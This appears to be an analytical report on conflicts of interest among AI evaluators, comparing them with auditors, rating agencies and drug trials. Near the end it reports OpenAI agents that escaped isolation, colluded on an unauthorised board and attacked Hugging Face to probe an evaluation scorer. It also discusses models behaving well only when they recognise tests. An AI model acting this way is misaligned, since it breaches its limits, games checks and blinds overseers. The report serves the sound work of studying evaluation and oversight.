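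Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the system card for its model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on how AI models behave in conversations about mental health, which included an evaluation of GPT-4o. This raises a further problem, because people tend to be lenient towards work they contributed to. However, the two subjects are different, so he wasn't simply checking his own earlier findings.

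These two ties were public, on the men's own websites and in OpenAI's system card, but a reader of the evaluation would have had to search each author's history to find them.

Bak-Coleman also points out that the clause on control covers only the developer under assessment. OpenAI could control an evaluator that assessed Anthropic without breaking that clause, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it. A competitor gains from a harsh report, so such an evaluator could make a safe model look dangerous. SecureBio's own rules already bar any AI developer from controlling its work.

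Bak-Coleman's example of a competitor's stake is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and if Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A small investment wouldn't normally give an investor much say in how a company does its research, but it might still worry OpenAI, which has to show Goodfire some of its most valuable secrets.

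His remaining objections are that AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, can't deal with an evaluator's hope of future access, and lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. For example, an evaluator could give its shares in a developer to a sibling, and no specific question in the checklist would reveal it. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts might cover this, but an evaluator in a hurry will probably only answer the questions on the form.

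The need for future access is a different kind of conflict because every evaluator that wants to test the next model has it. Disclosing it therefore doesn't help readers decide which evaluators to trust more. Only a change in the terms of access, such as a longer agreement, would reduce the conflict.

Some of Bak-Coleman's other complaints are weaker. He contrasts AEF-1's 19 pages with the single page medical journal editors need for their conflict-of-interest policy, but AEF-1 also covers access, methods and publication, so it was bound to be longer. His comparison of the evaluators with charities funded by oil or tobacco money shows why the public might distrust the evaluators, and he says explicitly that perception is part of his argument. But the comparison doesn't show which way their findings lean. Tobacco companies paid for research that made smoking look safer, whereas many AI safety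 donors give because they think AI is very dangerous.

### Pressure towards alarm

Those donors could push an evaluator to exaggerate. METR describes part of its purpose as providing "evidence-backed early warnings", and an organisation with that purpose may find it easier to raise money when it has something to warn about. Its staff may also have joined because they expected to find danger. In the marking example, an evaluator who thought a score of 58 was suspiciously low might recheck only the failures, find the six mistakes there and raise the score to 64, four points too high.

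Publicity adds to this pressure, because a dramatic finding attracts readers, donors and invitations to speak. METR's assessment of Anthropic included a good deal of uncertainty, and its staff disagreed about some of the results. METR published these doubts, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported them, but none appears in the headline. An evaluator that wanted more coverage of this kind could get it by leaving its doubts out.

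Unlike false reassurance, false alarms make warnings less reliable. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, an honest evaluator cleared 760 and raised alarms about 240, of which 160 were dangerous. If it changed one in ten of its clean reports to an alarm, it would raise 316 alarms, only 164 of them about dangerous models. The chance that an alarm was right would fall from 67% to 52%, while clean reports would be as reliable as before. Governments and customers who noticed the change would start to ignore warnings, including the true ones.

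Developers can also benefit from alarming results, and so may not want to suppress them, because a model that seems dangerous also seems powerful. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's faster progress on 5 November 2026, when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Investors may have liked the news even if it worried safety researchers, though the timing isn't evidence that METR inflated its estimate. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and called the work "a good illustration of why we think evaluators are a good idea", NDTV reported.

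Pressure from worried donors may not cancel out pressure from developers. Both may want a high score on general capabilities, the donors because it confirms their fears and the developer because it impresses investors. But they want opposite answers on whether the developer's safeguards work. Evaluators are therefore most likely to overstate results when measuring how capable a model is, except where a high score would trigger expensive restrictions, and most likely to be too lenient when judging how well the company controls it.

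Even where the two pressures do oppose each other, they can balance out on average and still leave every individual report wrong.

### What disclosure can and can't do

Disclosure helps most when someone can act on it. If a researcher discloses a job offer from the developer, the evaluator's managers can move them to another project, and a government can ask for a second opinion. A duty to disclose also gives evaluators a reason to avoid conflicts, because those that take no money from developers can advertise this, as METR does.

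An ordinary reader who learns that one member of an evaluation team was discussing a job with the developer can't tell whether to adjust the score by half a point, five points or not at all.

Disclosure can even make advice worse, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). In their experiment, people estimated the value of a jar of coins after seeing it briefly from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who could study it more closely. Estimators earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. Some estimators learned that their adviser had this conflict of interest.

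| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About $16 | About $14 |
| High estimates, undisclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by about $4. Estimators discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3, but this wasn't enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They made higher estimates and earned less than estimators who didn't know about the advisers' conflict of interest.

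Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, and they may feel that it is fairer to mislead someone who has been warned. Three years earlier, in an article that Management And Accounting Web summarises, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore predicted that auditors who disclosed their conflicts might become more biased. They also argued that investors can't accurately allow for a conflict even when they know about it.

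Advisers in the coin experiment had no reputation to protect, and nobody was going to check their work. An evaluator publishes under its own name, and experts may repeat its tests. It is also much harder to exaggerate a computed score than an estimate for a jar of coins. So although the experiment is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone, it is a poor guide to how much harm disclosure would do in AI evaluation.

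Recusal avoids having to decide how much to discount a person's judgement, but it loses some expertise. If five people independently judge a safeguard and one of them is biased by ten points, the average is two points off. Leaving that person out removes the bias and increases the random error of the average by only about 12%. The loss is much greater if the person is the team's only expert on the subject, or if nearly everyone in the field has a similar tie. In those cases, the expert could explain the evidence and others could make the final judgement, as the American cardiologists do.

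A few more questions could close several of AEF-1's gaps. Evaluators could report jobs, consulting and discussions about jobs from the past four years, any stake a competitor holds in them, and large donors' known holdings in AI companies. They could also say what each person with a conflict worked on, since a conflict matters more for someone who wrote the conclusions than for someone who maintained the software. Donors who object to publishing their investments could report them in broad bands.

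Someone would also have to check the answers. In September 2026, California's governor signed laws that set standards for independent verification organisations and create a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A registry could hold each evaluator's disclosures in one place, so readers wouldn't have to piece them together from personal websites.

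Disclosing the evidence behind a test can help readers judge the result more than knowing about the evaluator's conflicts of interest. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), proposes that evaluators share enough for others to judge the quality and limits of a test and, where feasible, to repeat it. An outsider who can rerun a test doesn't need to guess how much a job offer affected the result. Much of the evidence in embedded assessments is too confidential to share this way, so the choice of evaluator matters more.

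## What audits, credit ratings and drug trials show about paid assessors

To test whether payment biases an assessor, researchers need to compare the assessor's report with something else, ideally a new measurement by someone with no stake in the result. If they can't get one, they can use a report on the same subject by an assessor who was paid differently. Researchers have made these comparisons in several markets much older than AI evaluation, and the best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

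### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Most of the plants hired and paid a private auditor, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The formal safeguards were strict. An audit firm couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and one that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

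Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them.

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in a sample of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half the plants to the new arrangement and left the rest under the old one (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

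| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays a fee it negotiates | A central pool pays a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Back-checks | Very little checking | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

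Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the usual arrangement, without warning the auditors beforehand. The auditors had reported 84.5% of readings at these plants as within the legal limits, but only 55.7% of the colleges' readings were. For soot and dust, auditors reported 73% of plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Auditors seem to have made up numbers just low enough to pass, perhaps because a very low reading would have attracted attention.

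Changing the auditors' incentives removed around 80% of the false passes. Audits overstated compliance by 29 points under the old arrangement and by only about five under the new one. Plants knew when the auditor was coming, though not when the colleges were, so they could have switched on their filters for the day. But this was true under both arrangements, so it can't explain the drop. Day-to-day variation in pollution can't explain the 29-point gap either, because random differences would largely cancel out.

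Individual firms reported differently under the new arrangement, so its effect didn't come only from attracting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing result under the new one. Duflo and colleagues also compared these firms' reports with the back-checks, which were available for far fewer plants. The new arrangement still seemed to make the reports more accurate, but the difference could have been due to chance.

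About six months after the last audits, a survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off its power, compared with under 10% for plants that exceeded a limit by less than half. The estimated fall also depends heavily on a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1% of all readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

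### Which parts of the new arrangement worked

The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new arrangement got all of them. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception, since it started a year after the rest. Reported pollution at those plants then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. But Duflo and colleagues didn't assign the bonus at random, so this conclusion depends on assumptions about how reports would have changed without it.

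There is weaker evidence that back-checks had their own effect. Late in the trial, auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant under the usual arrangement reported more accurately at such plants, probably because they realised that more checks were possible. There is no similar evidence for random assignment or central payment, so the trial doesn't show that either would work alone.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings, or take a bribe from the plant. With back-checks alone, plants could choose their auditors, so auditors with a reputation for leniency would win business. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements. This reasoning is persuasive, but the trial didn't test it.

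A tentative estimate put the cost of the whole package, including equipment to reduce pollution, at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. The trial lasted only two years, though, and over a longer period the people doing the back-checks might have started colluding with the auditors.

### When a rating agency changed who paid

Credit rating agencies used to charge the investors who read their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the gap between these dates to study how the change affected S&P's ratings.

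Jiang and colleagues compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, the difference disappeared. They estimate that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. The higher ratings reduced the bonds' interest rates by roughly 0.1 percentage points. S&P raised its ratings only where it had more reason to please the issuer, either because the bond was likely to bring a higher fee or because the issuer had weaker credit and needed the help more.

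Comparing S&P with Moody's rules out explanations based on bond market changes that would have affected both agencies. But the comparison shows only that S&P became more generous, not that its new ratings were wrong. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers the more favourable explanation that issuers share more confidential information with an agency they have a contract with. After the switch, issuer-paid ratings became better and earlier predictors of default relative to investor-paid ones, and the more optimistic ratings went to companies that later earned higher profits.

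Both explanations may be partly right. An agency with inside information could rank bonds more accurately and still rate all of them slightly too high. Evaluators of AI models are in a similar position, because the relationship with the developer that gives them information also creates their conflict of interest.

Rating agencies that charge investors still have a conflict of interest, because investors have preferences too. An investor who already owns a bond, for instance, may want it rated highly. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that participants' ratings shifted with the paying investor's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who might have noticed it.

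### Adjustments to a rating agency's own model

Researchers can also compare an agency's ratings with its own rules. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of loans or bonds divided into slices. The safest slice is paid first and usually gets the top rating, AAA. The rating agency used a model to calculate how much of each pool could safely be rated AAA, and could then adjust the result.

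In a 2009 draft, Griffin and Tang reported that when a rating agency adjusted its model's results for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), 84% of the adjustments increased the share of the CDO rated AAA. On average, the adjustments added 12.1 percentage points. The fifth of CDOs that did worst in the model would have been 42.6% AAA without adjustment, but the agency allowed 69.4%. The fifth that did best got almost no adjustment.

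The size of the adjustments had little to do with obvious strengths such as insurance or an experienced manager. The agency also later downgraded CDOs with large adjustments more severely than the rest, though they should have done equally well if the adjustments had been accurate. Good judgement might still explain some of the adjustments, because a model can miss strengths in a particular deal.

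The agency also relaxed the standard behind the model. Griffin and Tang found that, until April 2007, 91.2% of CDOs with AAA ratings met only the agency's default standard for AA, the next grade down. Given both the adjustments and the lower standard, the average AAA slice had only enough protection for a BBB rating, several grades lower.

These comparisons show that the agency departed from its own rules in its clients' favor, but not how much of this was due to fees, because Griffin and Tang had no similar agency with a different source of income to compare it with. Duflo and colleagues mention a related study in which the team that monitored CDOs after their sale judged them more accurately than the team that handled new business. The two teams worked for the same agency, so this is some evidence that contact with clients mattered.

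Competition seems to have made the problem worse. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that agencies adjusted their ratings upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than slices rated by only one. This suggests that the agencies relaxed their ratings to match each other, in which case a second opinion adds little. If issuers had merely shopped for the more generous of two independent opinions, slices that satisfied both agencies should have been safer.

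### Auditors and their most important clients

DeAngelo's theory predicts that an auditor will be most lenient towards a client that provides a large share of its income. Evidence from credit ratings supports this. In research that Duflo and colleagues cite, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged issuers and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

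The evidence from financial audits is much less consistent, and the American studies that Francis and colleagues cite even point the other way. In Australia, Craswell, Stokes and Laughton (2002) found in *Auditor independence and fee dependence* that relying on a client for fees didn't make auditors less likely to issue a qualified opinion, a formal warning about the accounts. In *Client Importance, Institutional Improvements, and Audit Quality in China*, Chen, Sun and Wu (2010) found that individual Chinese auditors were less likely to issue such warnings to important clients from 1995 to 2000, but not from 2001 to 2004, after China had strengthened protection for investors.

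Such studies usually have no back-check. Researchers can compare an auditor's published opinion with opinions on similar companies, but they can't repeat the audit. An important client may get fewer warnings because it is healthier in ways the researchers can't measure, or because the auditor insisted on corrections before signing. A finding of no effect is therefore weak evidence that auditors are independent. The mixed results still count against the view that a large client always gets a lenient audit, and the Chinese result fits the idea that the risk of punishment can offset the influence of the fee.

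### Company money in medical research

Medical researchers have compared far more studies than researchers in auditing or credit ratings have. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is the latest cited edition of a review by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It covers 75 papers comparing company-funded research on drugs and medical devices with research that had other funding.

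| What the review compared | Ratio, company-funded to other studies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If half of independently funded studies had favourable results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of company-funded ones did. The interval for harms is wide enough to be consistent with a large difference in either direction. The previous edition found a similar ratio for favourable results, 1.24, from 14 papers covering 1,588 studies, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*.

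The flaws in method that reviewers normally check for don't explain the difference. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), the journal version, reports that company-funded studies were no worse at assigning patients to treatments, following them up or reporting all the planned outcomes. They were better at blinding, or hiding who was getting which treatment. A sponsor can do all of this well and still favour its product by choosing which patients to include or what to compare the product with.

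The review compares studies only with each other, so it can't show how far their results were from the truth about each drug. Company-funded studies may get better results partly because companies pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, which isn't bias. That doesn't as easily explain why the conclusions of these studies agreed with their results less often than in other studies, since a better drug should improve both. This finding comes from only six papers, but it suggests that some of the bias enters when people interpret the data.

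The ratios also don't show how much more effective the drugs appeared. According to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*, 19 papers looked at the size of the effect and got varying results, but Lundh and colleagues couldn't combine them because the papers reported their data differently.

### How far the evidence applies to frontier AI

These markets show that payment and the choice of assessor can bias reports, but they differ from AI evaluation in ways that affect the likely size of the bias and how easy it is to notice.

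| | Gujarat audits | Credit ratings | Drug trials | Frontier AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated measurement | New sample within weeks | Second agency rates the same bond | New trial of the same drug | Second test of the same model, if the developer allows it |
| Clients | Hundreds of plants | Many bond issuers, few arrangers of mortgage deals | Many companies | A handful of developers |
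| Legal liability | Loss of certificate, on paper | Lawsuits by investors | Regulators and lawsuits by patients | Largely untested |
| Agreed standards | Legal limits | Agencies' published default standards | Established trial methods | Voluntary rules, and thresholds that developers mostly set |
| Later feedback | Back-checks | Defaults and downgrades | Patients' health | Incidents that may be hard to trace |

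Repeating a measurement should in some ways be easier for AI than for pollution. A plant's emissions may change before the back-check, which in Gujarat typically came ten days after the audit, whereas a saved version of an AI model stays the same. The main obstacle is getting the developer's permission, at least until it releases the model. Interviews with staff and judgements about safeguards are harder to repeat, so back-checks would work best for tests of a model's capabilities.

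The small number of developers makes bias harder to detect. Duflo and colleagues had over 500 pairs of readings from plants under the usual arrangement, enough to show that the 29-point gap wasn't luck. If ten AI models each had a 56% chance of being within some safety limit, an honest evaluator would pass eight or more about 11% of the time. An evaluator as lenient as the Gujarat auditors could therefore go undetected for years.

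Legal liability is weaker for AI evaluators than for credit rating agencies. Investors who lose money on a badly rated security can point to the rating, the price they paid and their loss. Brattle's *Economic Considerations in Litigation Against the Credit Rating Agencies* (2012) surveys economic research relevant to such lawsuits. But someone harmed by an AI model may never have seen the evaluation, and would have to show that a better one would have prevented the harm. The threat of punishment also has to be credible. Auditors in Gujarat often filed false reports even though they could in theory lose their certificates.

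Agreed standards made the other comparisons possible. Griffin and Tang could measure how generous the agency was because it had a formal model and a published default standard. Duflo and colleagues could count false passes because the law set numerical limits. But many AI thresholds depend on words such as "substantial" or "meaningful", so two people may disagree about whether a report was lenient even when they agree on the test scores.

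The size of the effect in Gujarat is a poor guide to AI. Auditors there sold reports for less than the measurements cost, and the regulator hardly read them. Evaluators such as METR publish much of their method, so they are much less likely to invent data wholesale. Any bias in AI evaluations is probably more like the small increase in S&P's ratings, which was concentrated among the clients it had most reason to please, or like medical conclusions that go further than the results.

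Even accurate evaluations may not make AI developers more careful. In Gujarat, the plants that cut their pollution were mostly those that risked losing their power supply. Few AI developers face a comparable penalty for poor evaluation results.

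## What published frontier evaluations show about bias

In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues compared auditors' readings with new ones taken by people who had nothing to gain from the results. Nobody seems to have done the same for AI evaluation. The public evidence on frontier AI mostly concerns how much developers report, and only a little of it bears on whether evaluators distort their findings.

### The evidence that would reveal bias

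| Evidence | What it could show | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the same model by evaluators with different funders | Whether results vary with the funder | Some models have several evaluators, but they usually study different risks |
| Back-checks | Whether results hold up when someone else repeats the work | Outsiders have reanalysed METR's public data, but routine repeats of private tests don't seem to exist |
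| Later incidents | Whether models that evaluators cleared turned out to be dangerous | A few incidents, which are hard to match to particular reports |
| Counts of unpublished results | How far the published results are a selection | No public count |

SecureBio and METR both tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but SecureBio studied biology and METR studied software and research, so readers can't tell whether funders influenced the results by comparing the two reports. Even with well-matched tests, researchers would need a long time to detect a moderate bias. If each score varies around the truth with a standard deviation of 1 point and paid evaluators take off half a point, researchers would need about 63 models, each tested by one paid and one unpaid evaluator, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tests would change before developers released that many frontier models.

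Incidents provide even less data. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) warned that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack fits the warning, so METR doesn't seem to have been too lenient on this point. This is weak evidence, though, because an evaluator could also have been right by giving every company the same warning without testing anything.

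### How completely developers report their tests

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of evaluation reporting, covers social impacts such as bias and privacy, not catastrophic risks. It scored 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 sources that appeared after release. Of the later sources, 152 came entirely from third parties, 13 entirely from developers, and 18 from developers that tested their own models alongside others'.

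Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. However, only developers can report authoritatively on some subjects, such as the source of their data and the labour behind content moderation. In interviews, developers indicated that they often gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped product adoption or were required by regulation.

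Some of the contrast between developers and third parties probably comes from how Reuel and colleagues found their sources. They searched for third-party papers on each social impact, so nearly every paper they found would cover at least one. They included developers' release reports regardless of what the reports covered. They also excluded reports from METR, Apollo Research and AISI from their counts, because those reports mainly concern other subjects, such as biosecurity. The study is therefore good evidence that developers leave things out, but it provides little evidence about commissioned safety evaluations.

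A smaller study focused on dangerous capabilities, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), examined developers' reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers checked each report's account of its chemical and biological tests against STREAM, a standard that lists what readers need to know to judge such a test. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately before all three discussed their disagreements. They then invited the companies to comment.

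Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, a full account of how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, or concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong. Individual tests met far fewer criteria than the reports did combined. The best-reported test in the Gemini report at least partly met five of 19 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4. The researchers chose companies that were already unusually open, so reports from other developers were probably less complete.

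One omission hid an improvement in a model's hazardous knowledge. The o3 report included a virology test in which the model had to pick a single correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format that requires identifying every correct answer.

| Format | o1, the earlier model | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer, as in OpenAI's report | 59% | 59% |
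| All correct answers, as SecureBio recommends | 35% | 44% |

A reader of OpenAI's report would have thought that o3 was no better at virology than o1. Both models may have been too capable for the easier format to tell them apart. OpenAI stated which format it used but didn't explain how that choice might affect the comparison.

The Gemini report left out human scores, which would have shown that the model beat experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on three more. But the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did, so that comparison overstates the model's performance relative to theirs.

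### Why missing details don't prove bias

Both omissions made a model look less alarming, but Reed and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so these examples can't show that omissions usually favour the developer. SecureBio published its recommended format after the o3 report came out. The format OpenAI used gave o3 a higher score, which could worry readers who looked only at that number. STREAM also didn't exist when the companies wrote these reports. Developers may also leave out details because they are short of time, or because an example question could help someone make a weapon.

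Even a complete report can be biased, for instance if the evaluator stopped looking for better prompts early to please the developer. A reporting standard makes such bias easier to notice but does not rule it out.

Researchers could look for bias by checking whether developers omit a detail more often when disclosing it would look bad. For example, a developer might leave out human scores for 60% of the tests on which its model beat the experts, but only 20% of the others. Innocent reasons, such as a lack of time, wouldn't easily explain that difference. Three reports are far too few for this comparison.

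### METR's findings about Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research provides better evidence, because METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with its private writing. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

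In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic sounded less certain in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

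The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of research speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

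Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, since it was consistent with the company's central estimate, but it left out a doubt that would have made readers more worried. This is fairly direct evidence that a developer's public account can be more reassuring than its private one. It also shows that METR was willing to point this out while Anthropic controlled METR's access and could redact its report.

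METR might instead have been tempted to exaggerate, since some of its donors worry about AI. As some evidence against this, thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. METR also published results that weakened its main finding. Its best-known figure, a speed-up of 1.9 times in benchmark progress, ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices. Including other developers' models reduced it to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

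Some people at METR went further than its formal review. Ajeya Cotra, for example, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of the assessment and the company's policy. That doesn't show that METR softened the review, because the review covered the July models and she was writing after several more months of progress.

Bias could also have entered through the evidence METR received. Two Anthropic employees who worked closely with METR spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data and giving feedback. They were probably the best people to help, but if they favoured one interpretation, METR could have adopted it in good faith. thezvi quotes METR's disclosure that the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a small number of cases.

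Outsiders would struggle to correct such an error. The estimate includes unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its usual rate.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions" but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat reproduced the statement in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

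Anthropic doesn't seem to have punished METR for earlier criticism. In May, METR judged that Anthropic's previous report on the same risk didn't adequately support its conclusion. Three months later, METR's researchers began an assessment with more internal data than Anthropic had ever offered them. Anthropic may have agreed to the assessment before May, but it could still have cancelled afterward.

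### The Hugging Face report

The August report on the Hugging Face incident was also unfavourable to the company that provided access. METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their activity seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

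These findings revealed a serious failure of OpenAI's controls. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI couldn't have kept it secret by silencing the investigators. A report that played down a famous incident would also have damaged METR's reputation. Publishing an equally serious problem that nobody outside the developer knew about would be a stronger test of an evaluator's independence.

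### What published criticism can't rule out

Unfavourable reports are strong evidence that an evaluator doesn't suppress most bad news, but weak evidence that it never softens its findings. Suppose an honest evaluator seriously criticises the developer in 50% of its reports, one that suppresses most bad news does so in 10%, and one that softens only borderline findings does so in 40%. A reader then sees three seriously critical reports from one evaluator. If the reader initially thought honesty and suppression equally likely, the probability that the evaluator is honest rises from 50% to over 99%. If the alternative was occasional softening, it rises only to about 66%.

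Such reports also don't show what happened in evaluations that the public never heard about. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic didn't redact anything, and the reviewers made minor changes in response to its feedback but didn't change their conclusions. This is good evidence about that review, but if Anthropic had vetoed it, readers might never have known that it existed.

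The Frontier Risk Report may have had a similar problem. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), an automated summary of the project, states that METR gave each company a private report on its own models before publishing a report on the industry. A company could have left at any point, and METR would have treated it as never having taken part. If that is accurate, the public can't tell whether any company besides the four in the report took part and then left.

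A rule like this can make an industry look safer even if every published finding is correct. For example, if a third of the companies that joined a project had a serious problem, and half of those left after reading their private report, only a fifth of the remaining companies would have one. The rule may still have been worth accepting, because some companies might not have joined a first attempt without it. METR could keep much of that benefit by publishing the number of companies that left without naming them, though in such a small industry people might guess which ones they were.

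### Publicly funded evaluators

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) seems to offer the comparison that these cases lack, because taxpayers fund it and it doesn't need fees from developers. If AISI consistently found more danger than commissioned evaluators when both tested the same models for the same risks, that would suggest that commissions make evaluators lenient.

Agreement between METR and AISI would be harder to interpret, because both could be too lenient by the same amount. Developers give AISI access to unreleased models voluntarily, so it shares one of METR's main reasons to stay on good terms with them. The British government may also have its own reasons to avoid offending AI companies, for example if it hopes they will invest in the country.

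AISI and METR aren't entirely independent of each other. AISI helps fund METR, and METR lists AISI as a partner. They may therefore share methods or assumptions, and a mistake in one's work could appear in the other's.

Researchers could learn more by adding a third evaluator that tested the released model uninvited. If AISI and the commissioned evaluator both reported less danger than the uninvited one, their shared need for access might be the reason. But the released model usually has extra safeguards, which would tend to make the uninvited evaluator's results more reassuring and could hide any bias. The comparison would work best for a model whose weights anyone can download, because all three could test the same version.

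### Weak tests and biased evaluators

Redwood Research argued in 2026 that alignment assessments, which test whether a model does what its developers intend, are less reliable than developers state. This could be true even without any financial influence.

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary uses, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Evaluators will then see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of tests, a tenth of the true rate. A developer's own staff, a paid evaluator and a government institute would all find the same low rate, so replacing one with another wouldn't help.

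Reviewers who see only a developer's report can point out that a conclusion goes further than the evidence, but they can't discover misbehaviour that the developer's tests missed. Jurkovic and colleagues, for example, based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report and called it relatively lightweight.

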